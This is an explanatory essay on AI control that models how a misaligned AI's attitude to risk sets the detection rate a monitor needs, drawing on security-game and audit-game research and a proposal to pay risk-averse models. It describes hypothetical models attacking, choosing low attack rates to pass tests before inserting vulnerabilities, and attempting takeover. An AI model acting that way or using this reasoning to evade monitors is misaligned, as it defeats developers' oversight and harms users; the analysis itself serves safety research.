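# How a misaligned AI's attitude to risk changes what monitoring can achieve

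## Monitoring games and attitudes to risk

In AI safety research, a monitoring game is a simplified model of the choices made by a checker with limited capacity and an agent that can follow or break the rules. The agent is an untrusted model, a capable AI system that may be pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A trusted monitor, a weaker AI system that the developer believes is not misaligned, examines the untrusted model's output and can pass some of it to people, who have time to audit only a small share. An attack is any deliberate forbidden act by the untrusted model, large or small.

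Developers might accept this arrangement because they want useful work from a system before anyone can establish what its goals are. The protection it gives depends partly on how many attacks the monitor catches, and partly on whether the untrusted model decides to attack, since a model that expects to lose by attacking may never try. Economists have long analysed the same decision in people tempted to steal or cheat on their taxes, where attitudes to risk matter a good deal. Writers on AI safety start from the same simple decision theory but disagree about what attitudes to risk imply for AI systems. Some hold that a worst-case analysis can leave them out. Others want developers to make models risk-averse, so that they are easier to deter. Still others think models willing to gamble are safer, because monitors catch them early.

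### The decision and its three outcomes

The untrusted model makes one choice, between attacking now and carrying on working. If it carries on, it stays deployed and gets whatever continued use is worth by its own goals (its deployment value). If it attacks, either the attack succeeds, or the monitor catches it and the model loses its deployment value. A model with any reason to attack ranks success first, deployment second and being caught last.

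This simple version leaves out that a real attack can fail without anyone noticing, and that a model with no good opening today can wait for a better one. Being able to wait makes holding back more attractive than the single choice suggests. The simple version still shows where the model's attitude to risk affects its decision.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict what the model will do, because attacking is a gamble and working (in the simple version) is not. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assigns each outcome a number, its utility. To value a gamble, one multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), EU(L) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where L is the gamble, the xᵢ are its possible outcomes and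 the pᵢ are their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

An agent's attitude to risk depends on how those utilities relate to a countable quantity, such as money. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a coin flip that paid either 20 tokens (an invented currency) or nothing, and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount that an agent values the same as the gamble is its certainty equivalent. The coin flip pays 10 tokens on average, so an agent is risk-neutral if its certainty equivalent is 10, risk-averse if it is lower (say, 7) and risk-seeking if it is higher (say, 12).

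The shape of an agent's utility curve determines whether it prefers 10 sure tokens or a coin flip between 0 and 20. Suppose we graph utility against tokens and draw a straight line between the points on the curve at 0 and 20 tokens. The height of that line at 10 tokens is the expected utility of the coin flip. If the utility curve is itself straight, 10 sure tokens have the same utility, so the agent is indifferent. If the curve is concave, each further token adds less utility than the one before. The curve then lies above the line, and the agent prefers the sure 10 tokens. If the curve is convex, each further token adds more than the one before, so the curve lies below the line and the agent prefers the coin flip.

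One especially convenient family of utility functions is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, given by u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and a larger α means more risk aversion. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report that proposes training AI systems to have roughly these preferences, points out two properties that matter here. First, an agent with CARA preferences makes the same choices however much it already owns, because adding a fixed amount b to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor, e^(−αb), and so doesn't change how the options rank. Second, u(w) never exceeds 1 however large w grows, so beyond some point a bigger prize adds almost no utility.

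A risk-seeking agent has a negative α. The whole expression is then multiplied by −1 so that utility still increases with wealth. With α = −0.05, for example, the function becomes e^(0.05w) − 1.

### The attack threshold

With only three outcomes the arithmetic is short. Set the utility of caught at 0 and the utility of success at 1. This assumes nothing substantial, because utility has no natural zero or unit, in the same way that a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Call the utility of continued deployment v, which then lies between 0 and 1. If the attack succeeds with probability p, and the monitor catches the model otherwise, the expected utility of attacking is

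p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The utility of complying is v, so the model attacks when its chance of success, p, is greater than v, its attack threshold. Checking deters the attack if it catches more than a share 1 − v of attempts, provided the model estimates that share correctly.

The utility here is a probability because decision theorists use probabilities to measure utility. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much someone values a middling outcome by finding the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that she likes equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a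 scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. If Cardiff stands for a successful attack, Bangkok for deployment and Amsterdam for being caught, then 3/4 is the AI's attack threshold.

The continuity axiom assumes that such a point of indifference exists. The axiom fails if an outcome has infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pascal's wager as the classic case, in which any chance of eternal life outweighs every finite good. A model that put infinite value on a successful attack would attack at any probability of success above zero, so neither a finite deployment value nor an imperfect monitor could deter it.

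None of this requires an AI system to want things the way a person does. Philosophers disagree about whether utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to represent a pattern of preferences. The second reading is enough here, because v summarises which gambles the model would take. People tend to read more into v than that. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that a flattening utility curve shows which gambles over dollars an agent prefers, but not how hard it will work for an extra dollar.

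### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose the untrusted model cares about some resource. It gets 0 units if it is caught, 10 if it stays deployed, and 100 if an attack succeeds.

For a risk-neutral model the utility curve is straight, and the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. For a model with CARA preferences, rescaling the curve so that 0 units has utility 0 and 100 units has utility 1 gives

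v = (1 − e^(−10α)) / (1 − e^(−100α)).

With α = 0.05, the numerator is 0.393 and the denominator is 0.993, so the threshold is about 40%. For the risk-seeking model, with α = −0.05, the same formula gives about 0.4%. The three models face the same stakes and differ only in the curvature of their utility functions, but to deter them the monitor would have to catch about 60% of attacks by the risk-averse model, 90% by the risk-neutral one, and 99.6% by the risk-seeking one.

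The thresholds change as follows when deployment is worth more or less than 10 units, with success still at 100:

| Value of deployment | Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 39.6% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 92.4% | 50% | 7.6% |

The value of success also affects the three models very differently. If it rises from 100 units to 1,000 while the value of deployment stays at 10, the risk-neutral threshold drops from 10% to 1% and the risk-seeking threshold drops to almost zero. The risk-averse threshold barely moves, from 39.6% to 39.3%, because the utility curve is already close to its ceiling at 100 units. This is probably the most important practical difference between the three, because nobody knows how much a misaligned system would gain from a successful attack, and a sufficiently risk-averse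 model could be monitored without a precise estimate.

Calling a given α "risk-averse" can mislead unless the stakes are stated. The model with α = 0.05 values a coin flip between 0 and 1 unit at 0.494 units, close to the average of 0.5. It would look risk-neutral in a test at that scale because a short stretch of its utility curve is nearly straight. The same model values a coin flip between 0 and 100 units at only 13.7 units, far below the average of 50.

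### When the model has nothing to lose

The top row of the table matters most for what follows. If deployment is worth nothing to the model, its attitude to risk makes no difference. The threshold is then zero for every value of α, and all three models attack at any chance of success above zero.

A risk-averse agent gives up a chance of more to protect something it would otherwise keep. When staying in use is worth no more than getting caught, only two payoffs remain, a good one and a bad one, and any agent that prefers the good one will do whatever makes it most likely. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same point about training. If an AI system can receive only two possible payments, its best policy is to maximise the chance of the higher one, whatever its attitude to risk. The report's example of a system with "little to lose" wants to make paperclips and expects its developers to modify it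 or shut it down as soon as it starts. Making such a system more cautious about resources, without giving it any, would not restrain it.

The effect also appears when deployment is worth slightly more than zero, because risk aversion multiplies the restraining effect of whatever the model has to lose. In the example, the risk-averse threshold is then about five times the risk-neutral one, but both are still very low, at roughly 0.5% and 0.1% for a deployment value of 0.1 units.

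The model also has less to lose from being caught if it thinks its position is insecure even when it behaves well. Suppose it expects a 50% chance that the developer will soon replace it with a successor however well it behaves, leaving it no better off than if the monitor had caught it. Complying is then also a gamble, with expected utility v/2, and every threshold in the example halves, to about 20%, 5% and 0.2%.

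This result can also arise outside expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion among the four main challenges to that theory, and some rival theories treat caution as separate from the shape of the utility curve. In the rank-dependent theories of John Quiggin and Lara Buchak, an agent can give a gamble's better outcomes less weight than their probabilities alone would. Suppose a model has a straight utility curve but treats a probability p of success as if it were p². It attacks when p² > v, so its threshold is the square root of v. If deployment is worth 10 units, the threshold rises from 10% to about 32%. If deployment is worth nothing, the threshold is still zero, and the model attacks however small its chance of success.

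### Valuing deployment and being risk-averse

An AI model can value staying in use without being risk-averse, and vice versa. People often confuse the two properties, presumably because both raise the attack threshold.

A risk-neutral model for which deployment is worth 40 units has a threshold of 40%. The risk-averse model in the example has almost the same threshold, although deployment is worth only 10 units to it. An observer who saw one of these models decline an attack with a 30% chance of success and take one with a 45% chance could not tell which model it was. To find out, she would have to vary the stakes. If success were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the risk-neutral model's threshold would fall to 4%, while the risk-averse model's would stay at about 39%. Only the risk-neutral model would then take an attack with a 20% chance of success. A developer who had attributed a model's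 earlier restraint to risk aversion would therefore wrongly expect it to continue at higher stakes if the model had held back only because it had a lot to lose relative to what it could gain.

A risk-averse model can still be poorly restrained when it has little to lose. At a deployment value of 1 unit, the risk-averse model has a threshold of 4.9%, about half that of the risk-neutral model at a deployment value of 10. A risk-seeking model can also be hard to tempt if it has much to lose. The α = −0.05 model has a threshold of about 60% at a deployment value of 90 units.

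The same confusion can arise in experiments. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a subject who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for a large sum. Economists often represent both with a single parameter, though they are distinct concepts. In one of the replies the researchers collected, Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a coin flip between 80 and 10, which averages 45. Taken at face value, this choice shows very strong risk aversion about autonomy. However, the reason the model gave was that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. The researchers warn that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. If this was the real reason, the choice shows that the model was not trying to get more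 autonomy, but reveals very little about how it treats risk.

### Risk-averse in what?

Attitudes to risk are always about some quantity, and a model can be risk-averse about one quantity and risk-neutral about another. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of hedge fund traders. Most are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design salaries and bonuses to make them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

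Sometimes the two attitudes follow from each other. Suppose a model has a single goal that it either reaches or doesn't. Under expected utility theory, it is risk-neutral in its chance of reaching the goal, however many resources the goal requires, because that chance is its expected utility. But its apparent attitude to risk in resources depends on that requirement. If the goal requires at least 80 units, the 10 units from deployment are useless to the model, so its threshold is zero and it looks extremely risk-seeking. If the goal requires only 5 units, deployment already provides enough, so its threshold is 100% and it looks extremely risk-averse.

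Time in use works similarly. Suppose a model values each month of deployment but discounts later months at a constant rate δ. The total value of T months is then (1 − e^(−δT))/δ, which is the CARA curve again up to a constant, with δ in place of α. The model would prefer a certain 10 months to an even chance of 20 months or none. It is risk-averse in months but risk-neutral in discounted value, so someone who knew only its choices about months could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is cautious in general.

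Tests of current systems show differences of this kind. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's attitude to risk stayed close to its purely numerical baseline when it gambled over tokens, but it became much more cautious in scenarios about its own autonomy, influence, energy supply and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were near risk-neutral in almost every scenario. The exception was an investment portfolio.

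Deterrence depends on how risk-averse the AI is about whatever it would gain from a successful attack. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a developer who trains a model to be risk-averse in "points", a score that the developer controls and can hand out freely. The model might come to care about paperclips as well as points, and it might be close to risk-neutral in the resources it could use to make paperclips. A successful attack would bring it such resources, so even genuine risk aversion about points would then do little to raise its attack threshold.

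## The view that a worst-case analysis can ignore risk attitude

A developer who doesn't know an untrusted model's goals usually doesn't know its attitude to risk either. The developer can still choose safeguards by how they perform against the most damaging thing the model could do, without estimating α or the attack threshold. This approach has been proven to work for zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Monitoring an AI is not a zero-sum game, and how much that matters depends mostly on how much harm a successful attack would do.

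### How analysts set the attack probability

Any estimate of the harm from an untrusted model needs a figure for how often the model attacks. An analyst can assume a figure or work out which rate would serve the model best. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does both for the same hypothetical coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests on the assistant and then uses it for 10,000 tasks if the assistant never deliberately writes insecure code during the tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

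Suppose the analyst assumes that a misaligned assistant attacks on 1% of inputs. The assistant would then pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. This result follows almost entirely from the assumed 1%.

Kovařík and colleagues then let the assistant choose its own attack rate, p. They assumed that it cannot tell tests from real work, so the same rate applies to both. The assistant gets nothing if the company doesn't deploy it. If the company does, it gets 1 for each task on which it attacks and u for each task on which it complies. Its expected payoff is

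(1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000.

If u is 0, the best rate is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it later inserts about 10 vulnerabilities. The chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned is now 27%.

The derived rate is very sensitive to u. The same formula gives a rate of zero once u exceeds 1/1001, so an assistant that valued an ordinary task a thousandth as much as an attack would never attack. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying results from such simplified models to reality, and a developer would be foolish to rely on this result.

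The rate also depends on attitude to risk. The payoff above simply counts vulnerabilities, which makes the assistant risk-neutral about them. If we give it the CARA curves from the earlier worked example instead, with each vulnerability as one unit and u still at 0, the best rates are as follows:

| Attitude to risk | Best attack rate | Chance of passing the tests | Average vulnerabilities if it passes |
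|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | 0.08% | 44% | 8 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.10% | 37% | 10 |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 0.14% | 25% | 14 |

None of these assistants values deployment without attacks, but their attitudes to risk still matter because each one chooses how much to try to gain from an attack. In the three-outcome game, the value of a successful attack was fixed.

So an analyst who derives the attack rate must know a lot about the attacker. Game-theoretic work on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned, tends to look for the worst case instead. *Games for AI Control*, by Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, lets the developer move first and reduces the contest to a zero-sum game. This reduction is possible because the attacker cannot affect the part of the score that measures usefulness. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI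 control*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that practitioners choose pessimistic assumptions because these may well be true, safeguards that work under them also work if they are false, and they make evaluation cleaner.

### The guarantee in zero-sum games

The best argument that risk attitude can be left out comes from research on guarding airports and similar sites. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) studied a game in which a defender has m guards for n targets. She chooses the probability of guarding each target, and the probabilities can add up to at most m. The attacker sees these probabilities, then attacks one target and succeeds if it is unguarded. Each player's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether the attack succeeds.

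In this game the defender commits to her probabilities in advance, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a natural restriction, her best strategy with commitment is also an equilibrium strategy without it.

Earlier work on these games assumed a risk-neutral attacker. Qian and colleagues point to studies which concluded that terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, are risk-averse, and they attribute this to the groups' limited resources. Because a defender rarely knows how risk-averse her attacker is, Qian and colleagues allowed for every utility curve that passes through zero, always rises and is concave. Their definition of concave includes straight lines, so the set includes the risk-neutral attacker. The robust strategy is the coverage that gives the defender the best result against whichever attacker in this set is worst for her.

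Some targets will attract no attacker in the set. Suppose the defender covers two targets half the time each. At the first, the attacker gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 2 if he fails. At the second, he gains 2 or loses 1. His chance of success is the same at both, and he does better at the second whether he succeeds or fails, so every attacker prefers it and the robust strategy lets the defender disregard the first. The maximin strategy instead gives the best result on the assumption that the attacker always picks the target that is worst for the defender, even if he has no reason to.

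By Theorem 4 of the paper, the robust and maximin strategies are the same in a zero-sum game. In the proof, for any coverage the defender chooses, there is a target where an attack would give her the lowest expected payoff. No attacker can push her expected payoff below that, because he has to attack one of the targets. In a zero-sum game, the target with the lowest expected payoff for the defender has the highest for the attacker, so a risk-neutral attacker would choose it. He belongs to the set, so the worst attacker in the set holds her to exactly that payoff. Any given coverage therefore gets the same score under the robust and maximin criteria, so both criteria select the same coverage.

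The only fact the proof uses about the set of attackers is that it includes a risk-neutral one, so the proof would still work if the defender also worried about risk-seeking attackers.

A small example shows what the theorem guarantees. The defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on A and 2 from a successful attack on B, and loses 1 if he fails at either. The defender's payoffs are the opposite. Her maximin strategy is to cover A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so she loses 0.2 on average whichever target he attacks. A risk-averse attacker chooses A, where he has a 60% chance of gaining 1, and a risk-seeking attacker chooses B, where he has a 40% chance of gaining 2. The defender doesn't need to know which of them she faces, because her average loss is the same against both.

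The theorem gives the defender a guarantee, but it doesn't predict what a given attacker will do, or even how often he will attack, because every attacker in this game has to attack something. Suppose we let him choose not to attack, with a payoff of zero for both sides. The game is still zero-sum, and the defender's strategy and guarantee don't change. But an attacker with CARA preferences and an α above about 0.41 would now never attack, while a risk-neutral one would attack every time.

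### What goes wrong when payoffs are not opposed

A defender can ignore risk attitude either by preparing for the worst at every target or by assuming that the attacker is risk-neutral. Both lead to the same coverage in a zero-sum game, but they can lead to very different results in other games.

The first example in Qian and colleagues keeps the attacker's payoffs from the game above and changes only the defender's:

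| Target | Defender, if the attack fails | Defender, if it succeeds | Attacker, if it fails | Attacker, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | x | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Here x can be as low as we like. A successful attack on A might be catastrophic for the defender but bring the attacker only a modest gain.

If the defender plans for a risk-neutral attacker, she again covers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.2 to him on average, so he is indifferent between them. By the usual convention, an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender, which here is B, so she expects an average payoff of 0.2. But a risk-averse attacker prefers A, where the prize is smaller but more likely, and the defender's average payoff becomes 0.4 + 0.6x. If x is −100, her average payoff is −59.6, and it falls without limit as x falls.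 If she had kept the guard at A, he would have attacked B and she would have lost 1.

She can do better than that by splitting her coverage evenly. An attack is then equally likely to succeed at either target and B offers the bigger prize, so any attacker who prefers more to less chooses B, whatever his attitude to risk. With x at −100, her average payoffs are as follows:

| Strategy | Coverage of A and B | Against a risk-neutral attacker | Against a risk-averse attacker |
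|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a risk-neutral attacker | 40% and 60% | 0.2 | −59.6 |
| Maximin | 98% and 2% | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Robust | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |

The maximin strategy is safe but wasteful, because it uses nearly all the coverage to prevent an attack on A that half the coverage would have prevented. The robust strategy gives up 0.2 if the attacker is risk-neutral and avoids a loss of almost 60 if not.

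Qian and colleagues found the same order in larger games. They averaged results over 20 games with 50 targets each, drawing each side's rewards at random between 11 and 40 and its penalties between −11 and −40. They also tested a fourth strategy, which allows for a limited error in each of the attacker's payoffs. Against the worst attacker in the set, the robust strategy did best, followed by the one that allows for errors, then maximin, then the plan for a risk-neutral attacker. The pattern was similar when the attacker picked at random among the targets that some risk-averse attacker might choose.

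They also varied how closely the two sides' payoffs opposed each other, using 20 guards for the 50 targets. The differences between the strategies shrank as the games came closer to zero-sum, and disappeared when the games were fully zero-sum.

The defender's results also got worse as the payoffs went from unrelated to exactly opposed. In small games with three targets and one guard, her average payoff from the robust strategy fell from −4.60 to −7.64. When an attacker wants something other than the defender's loss, she can steer him towards targets that matter less to her, but only if she takes account of what he wants.

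These games were randomly generated, so the order of the strategies is better evidence than the size of the gaps. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) reports similar results from a related model run on wildlife protection data from Lobéké National Park. In this model, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and a defender who planned for the players' actual risk preferences could do better than one who assumed everyone was risk-neutral.

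### Why monitoring an AI is not zero-sum

When an untrusted model does ordinary work, the developer gets useful output, the model gets its deployment value, and both may prefer this to having the model switched off. Monitoring is therefore not a zero-sum game, in which the developer would lose whenever the model got something it wanted, though a successful attack may be roughly zero-sum.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a simple game with this structure. People choose whether to trust an AI system or act against it first, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the system gains more from avoiding a confrontation, it cooperates as long as people trust it. According to the paper, a system certain that people will act against it might fight immediately. A developer's pessimism can therefore do harm, because preparing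 for an attack by making the model's position hopeless gives the model a reason to attack.

To put the possibility of good behaviour into a security game, one has to let the attacker abstain. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, showed how to do this for settings such as a hospital that checks whether its employees look at patients' records without permission. The auditor can inspect one of n targets. She announces in advance how likely she is to inspect each, together with a fine x for anyone she catches. An employee who commits a violation at a target that she inspects with probability p expects

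p(Uᵃ − x) + (1 − p)Uᵘ,

where Uᵃ is what the violation brings him if she inspects it, before the fine, and Uᵘ is what it brings him if she doesn't.

Blocki and colleagues then add a dummy target, at which every payoff and the fine are zero. An employee who "attacks" the dummy target is obeying the rules, and he does so when every real violation has a negative expected payoff. Once obeying the rules is his best choice, the auditor should set the fine as low as she can without changing that, because fines also harm her, for example by creating a fearful workplace.

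For an AI system, the payoffs at the dummy target should not be zero. If the model abstains, it gets its deployment value and the developer gets the benefit of its work. Both payoffs are positive, so the game is not zero-sum, and whether the model abstains depends on its attack threshold.

Suppose there are 50 equally attractive places to attack, and the model's payoffs are those of the earlier worked example (10 units for deployment, 100 for success). The developer has to keep the model's chance of success below its threshold at all 50 places to make abstaining its best choice. She needs the capacity to check about 30 places at a time if the model is risk-averse, 45 if it is risk-neutral and practically all 50 if it is risk-seeking.

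With capacity for 35 checks, she would deter only the risk-averse model. Under the maximin strategy she would also spread them evenly, so in this case the model's attitude to risk doesn't affect where she should look, but it does affect whether she should deploy the model and how much checking is worth paying for.

### Over-caution and wrong guesses

Checking 35 places out of 50 catches 70% of attacks. Suppose an uneventful deployment is also worth 10 units to the developer, she loses 100 if an attack succeeds, and she gets nothing if she catches the model or never deploys it. If the model attacks, she loses 30 on average, so a developer who prepares for the worst doesn't deploy it. This saves her the average loss of 30 if the model is the risk-neutral one. But the risk-averse model, with a threshold of about 40%, would have declined a 30% chance of success, so in that case she forgoes 10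 units by not deploying it.

Let q be the probability she assigns to the model abstaining. Deployment is worth it if 10q is greater than 30(1 − q), so she has to be more than 75% confident that the model will abstain. In general, if B is the benefit of an uneventful deployment and L is her average loss when the model attacks, q has to exceed L/(B + L).

The confidence she needs depends heavily on how much she would lose from a successful attack. If she would lose only 5 units, L is 1.5 and she needs to be just 13% confident, but if she would lose 10,000, L is 3,000 and she needs to be 99.7% confident. This is because she can never lose more than B by being too cautious, while her loss from a wrong guess grows with the damage an attack can do. For catastrophic attacks, the worst-case view seems right in practice even though its zero-sum assumption is false, because nobody can currently be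 99.7% sure of a model's attitude to risk. For small attacks, it is likely to waste a lot of useful work.

Being slightly wrong about an attacker can also hurt the defender. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) note in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* that, under the standard solutions for games with several defenders, slight uncertainty about the attacker's utility can change the defenders' payoffs dramatically.

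The approach of Qian and colleagues suggests a compromise in which the developer prepares for the worst model that is still plausible. Suppose the developer is confident that the model is not risk-seeking but knows nothing more about its utility curve. A model that is not risk-seeking has a concave or straight curve, so 10 guaranteed units must have at least a tenth of the utility of 100. The attack threshold is then at least 10%, so a monitor that catches more than 90% of attacks deters every model of this kind, and the developer does not need to estimate α.

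However, the developer still needs to know roughly how much the model would gain from a successful attack compared with deployment. If success were worth 1,000 units to it, the guaranteed threshold would be only 1%. If she cannot rule out a risk-seeking model, there is no guaranteed threshold, because a sufficiently convex curve can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. There is also no guaranteed threshold if she cannot rule out a model that gets nothing from deployment. In either case, the worst plausible model attacks at almost any chance of success, and the compromise leads to the same advice as the worst-case view.

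## The view that a risk-averse model is easier to deter

A developer who cannot rule out that a model is risk-seeking, or that it gets nothing from deployment, could try to train a model with neither trait. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, which the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that AI companies make their models risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and pay them for complying. The companies would still try to give their models the right goals, and the payments would protect the companies if that failed.

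### Giving the model something to lose

Promising to pay the would-be paperclip maker described earlier would give it a deployment value it otherwise lacks, and so a reason to comply. It would receive money as long as nobody caught it doing anything forbidden, and it could spend that money on paperclips or anything else that passed some vetting. If it attacked and failed, it would lose all future payments.

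Thornley and MacAskill mostly discuss the largest possible attack, an attempt to take over the universe. Suppose the model thinks it has a 50% chance of success. If it is risk-neutral in resources, the developer has to offer it more than half of the universe, even if it is sure the developer will keep the promise. Most of the universe would then go to paperclips, the model might use its share to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer. If the model is risk-averse, it can prefer a guaranteed, modest amount of resources to a 50% chance of getting the whole universe.

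### When a deal is possible

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p and brings the model W dollars, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the model complies, the developer pays it x dollars with probability q, and otherwise she breaks her promise and it gets nothing. A model with CARA preferences complies when

q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p(1 − e^(−αW)).

If W is very large, e^(−αW) is practically zero and the right-hand side is just p. Rearranging gives the smallest payment that works:

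x > (1/α) ln(q / (q − p)).

Thornley and MacAskill use α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars, a 50% chance of success and a 51% chance of payment. The formula gives 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so an offer of $394 is enough. The formula does not contain W, so the answer is the same whether success would bring a billion dollars or the whole universe.

The formula works only if q is greater than p. In other words, the model has to think that payment is likelier than success. The same condition applies to a risk-neutral model, unless the developer can offer it more than it could take by force. Risk aversion matters once the condition holds, because a small payment is then enough:

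| Chance of success | Chance of payment | Payment needed if risk-averse (α = 0.01) | Payment needed if risk-neutral (share of the prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 | 20% |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | 99% | $71 | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 | 99.1% |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments. If the model discounts the future at 10% a year, that equals about 10 cents a day. For a system that produces 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, this is roughly 0.1% of what companies charged for their best models in 2026. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more than the minimum, in case the developer has misjudged how cautious the model is or how much it trusts her.

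A developer could easily misjudge the model's risk aversion, α. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment is 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think this could still be worth paying for superintelligent work. But such a model is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it would look risk-neutral in a test with prizes of that size. The deal could therefore work with models that don't seem risk-averse, but a developer who had run only small-stakes tests wouldn't know whether to offer hundreds of dollars or millions.

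### What payment does to audits

Payment also changes how many attacks the monitor has to catch. Suppose a model is certain of future pay worth $500, and a successful attack would bring it $1 billion. If the model is risk-neutral, its attack threshold is one in two million, so it would attack even if the monitor caught 99.9999% of attempts. If it is risk-averse with α = 0.01, its threshold is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%, so a monitor that catches 1% of attempts would deter it. In the earlier example with 50 equally attractive places to attack, the developer would need to be able to check only one place at a time.

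*Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same point about auditing a model's work. A risk-neutral model will hand in bad work and risk an audit because it values takeover so highly, whereas a risk-averse model values takeover only slightly more than a secure wage.

The wage has to be secure, though. If the model in the example assigns only a 51% chance to the developer paying, its threshold falls to about 51%. The monitor then has to catch about 49% of attempts, which takes 25 checks at a time instead of one. Each percentage point of doubt about payment raises the required detection rate by roughly one percentage point.

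Only future pay deters a model, because by the time it is caught it has already received the rest. A model that earns 10 cents a day and knows that its developer will retire it in ten days has $1 left to lose, and its threshold is at most 1%. The developer could fix this by holding back a larger sum until after the model retires, but the model would have to trust her to pay it.

### Near-certain success and doubtful promises

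No payment can restrain a model that is more confident of seizing power than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim the proposal at weaker models, including the same powerful model at an earlier stage of training. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the target as a system capable enough to try to seize power but not to be sure of success. Such a system would have reason to suspect that any apparent opportunity to seize power was a test. In return for payment, it might reveal that it was misaligned or help to make its successors safe.

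This reply is reasonable, but it means the proposal gains developers time, and its value depends on how they use that time. A deterred model also doesn't make the failed attempts that would warn developers, which is the main reason some people prefer models that gamble.

A model's doubt that it will be paid is a problem even with weaker models, and the developer can't solve it by offering more. If the model with α = 0.01 thinks the developer has a 51% chance of keeping her word, increasing the offer from $394 to $1 billion raises its threshold only from just over 50% to 51%. The model has good reason to doubt, because its developer controls nearly everything it sees, developers and users are likely to make fake offers to AI systems, and society might change completely before a distant payment is due.

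To build trust, Thornley and MacAskill recommend that companies pay their models, in training as well as in use. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Governments could let AI systems own property and sign contracts. Small payments also help, because a company can build a long record of making them and the model knows that they cost the company little. This argument is convincing for a daily wage of a few cents, but less so for large sums due years later, when the company's record may be a poor guide to what it will do.

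Outsiders might try to hire the model away from its developer. Risk aversion protects the developer if the model thinks she is more likely to pay, since it prefers a 51% chance of $394 from her to a 50% chance of any amount, however large, from anyone else. But if the model thought an outsider was 60% likely to pay, he could outbid her $394 with $180. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that outsiders will usually be less credible than the developer, because they have no record of paying and any approach from them might be one of her tests.

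### Copies, reflection and disasters

A company may run many copies of the same model at once. If each copy cares about the others' resources as much as its own, a single wage is enough to restrain them all. If it doesn't care about the others' resources, each copy needs its own wage. To be safe, Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost about $100,000 a day. Paying each the $1,000 a day that the less risk-averse model requires would cost $1 billion a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that a company in this position could defer most of the payments, or pay the model to reveal its misalignment and then run fewer copies of it.

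A sophisticated model might also abandon risk aversion after reasoning about it. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems foolish, but they reply that CARA preferences are at least coherent. These preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit the model through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.

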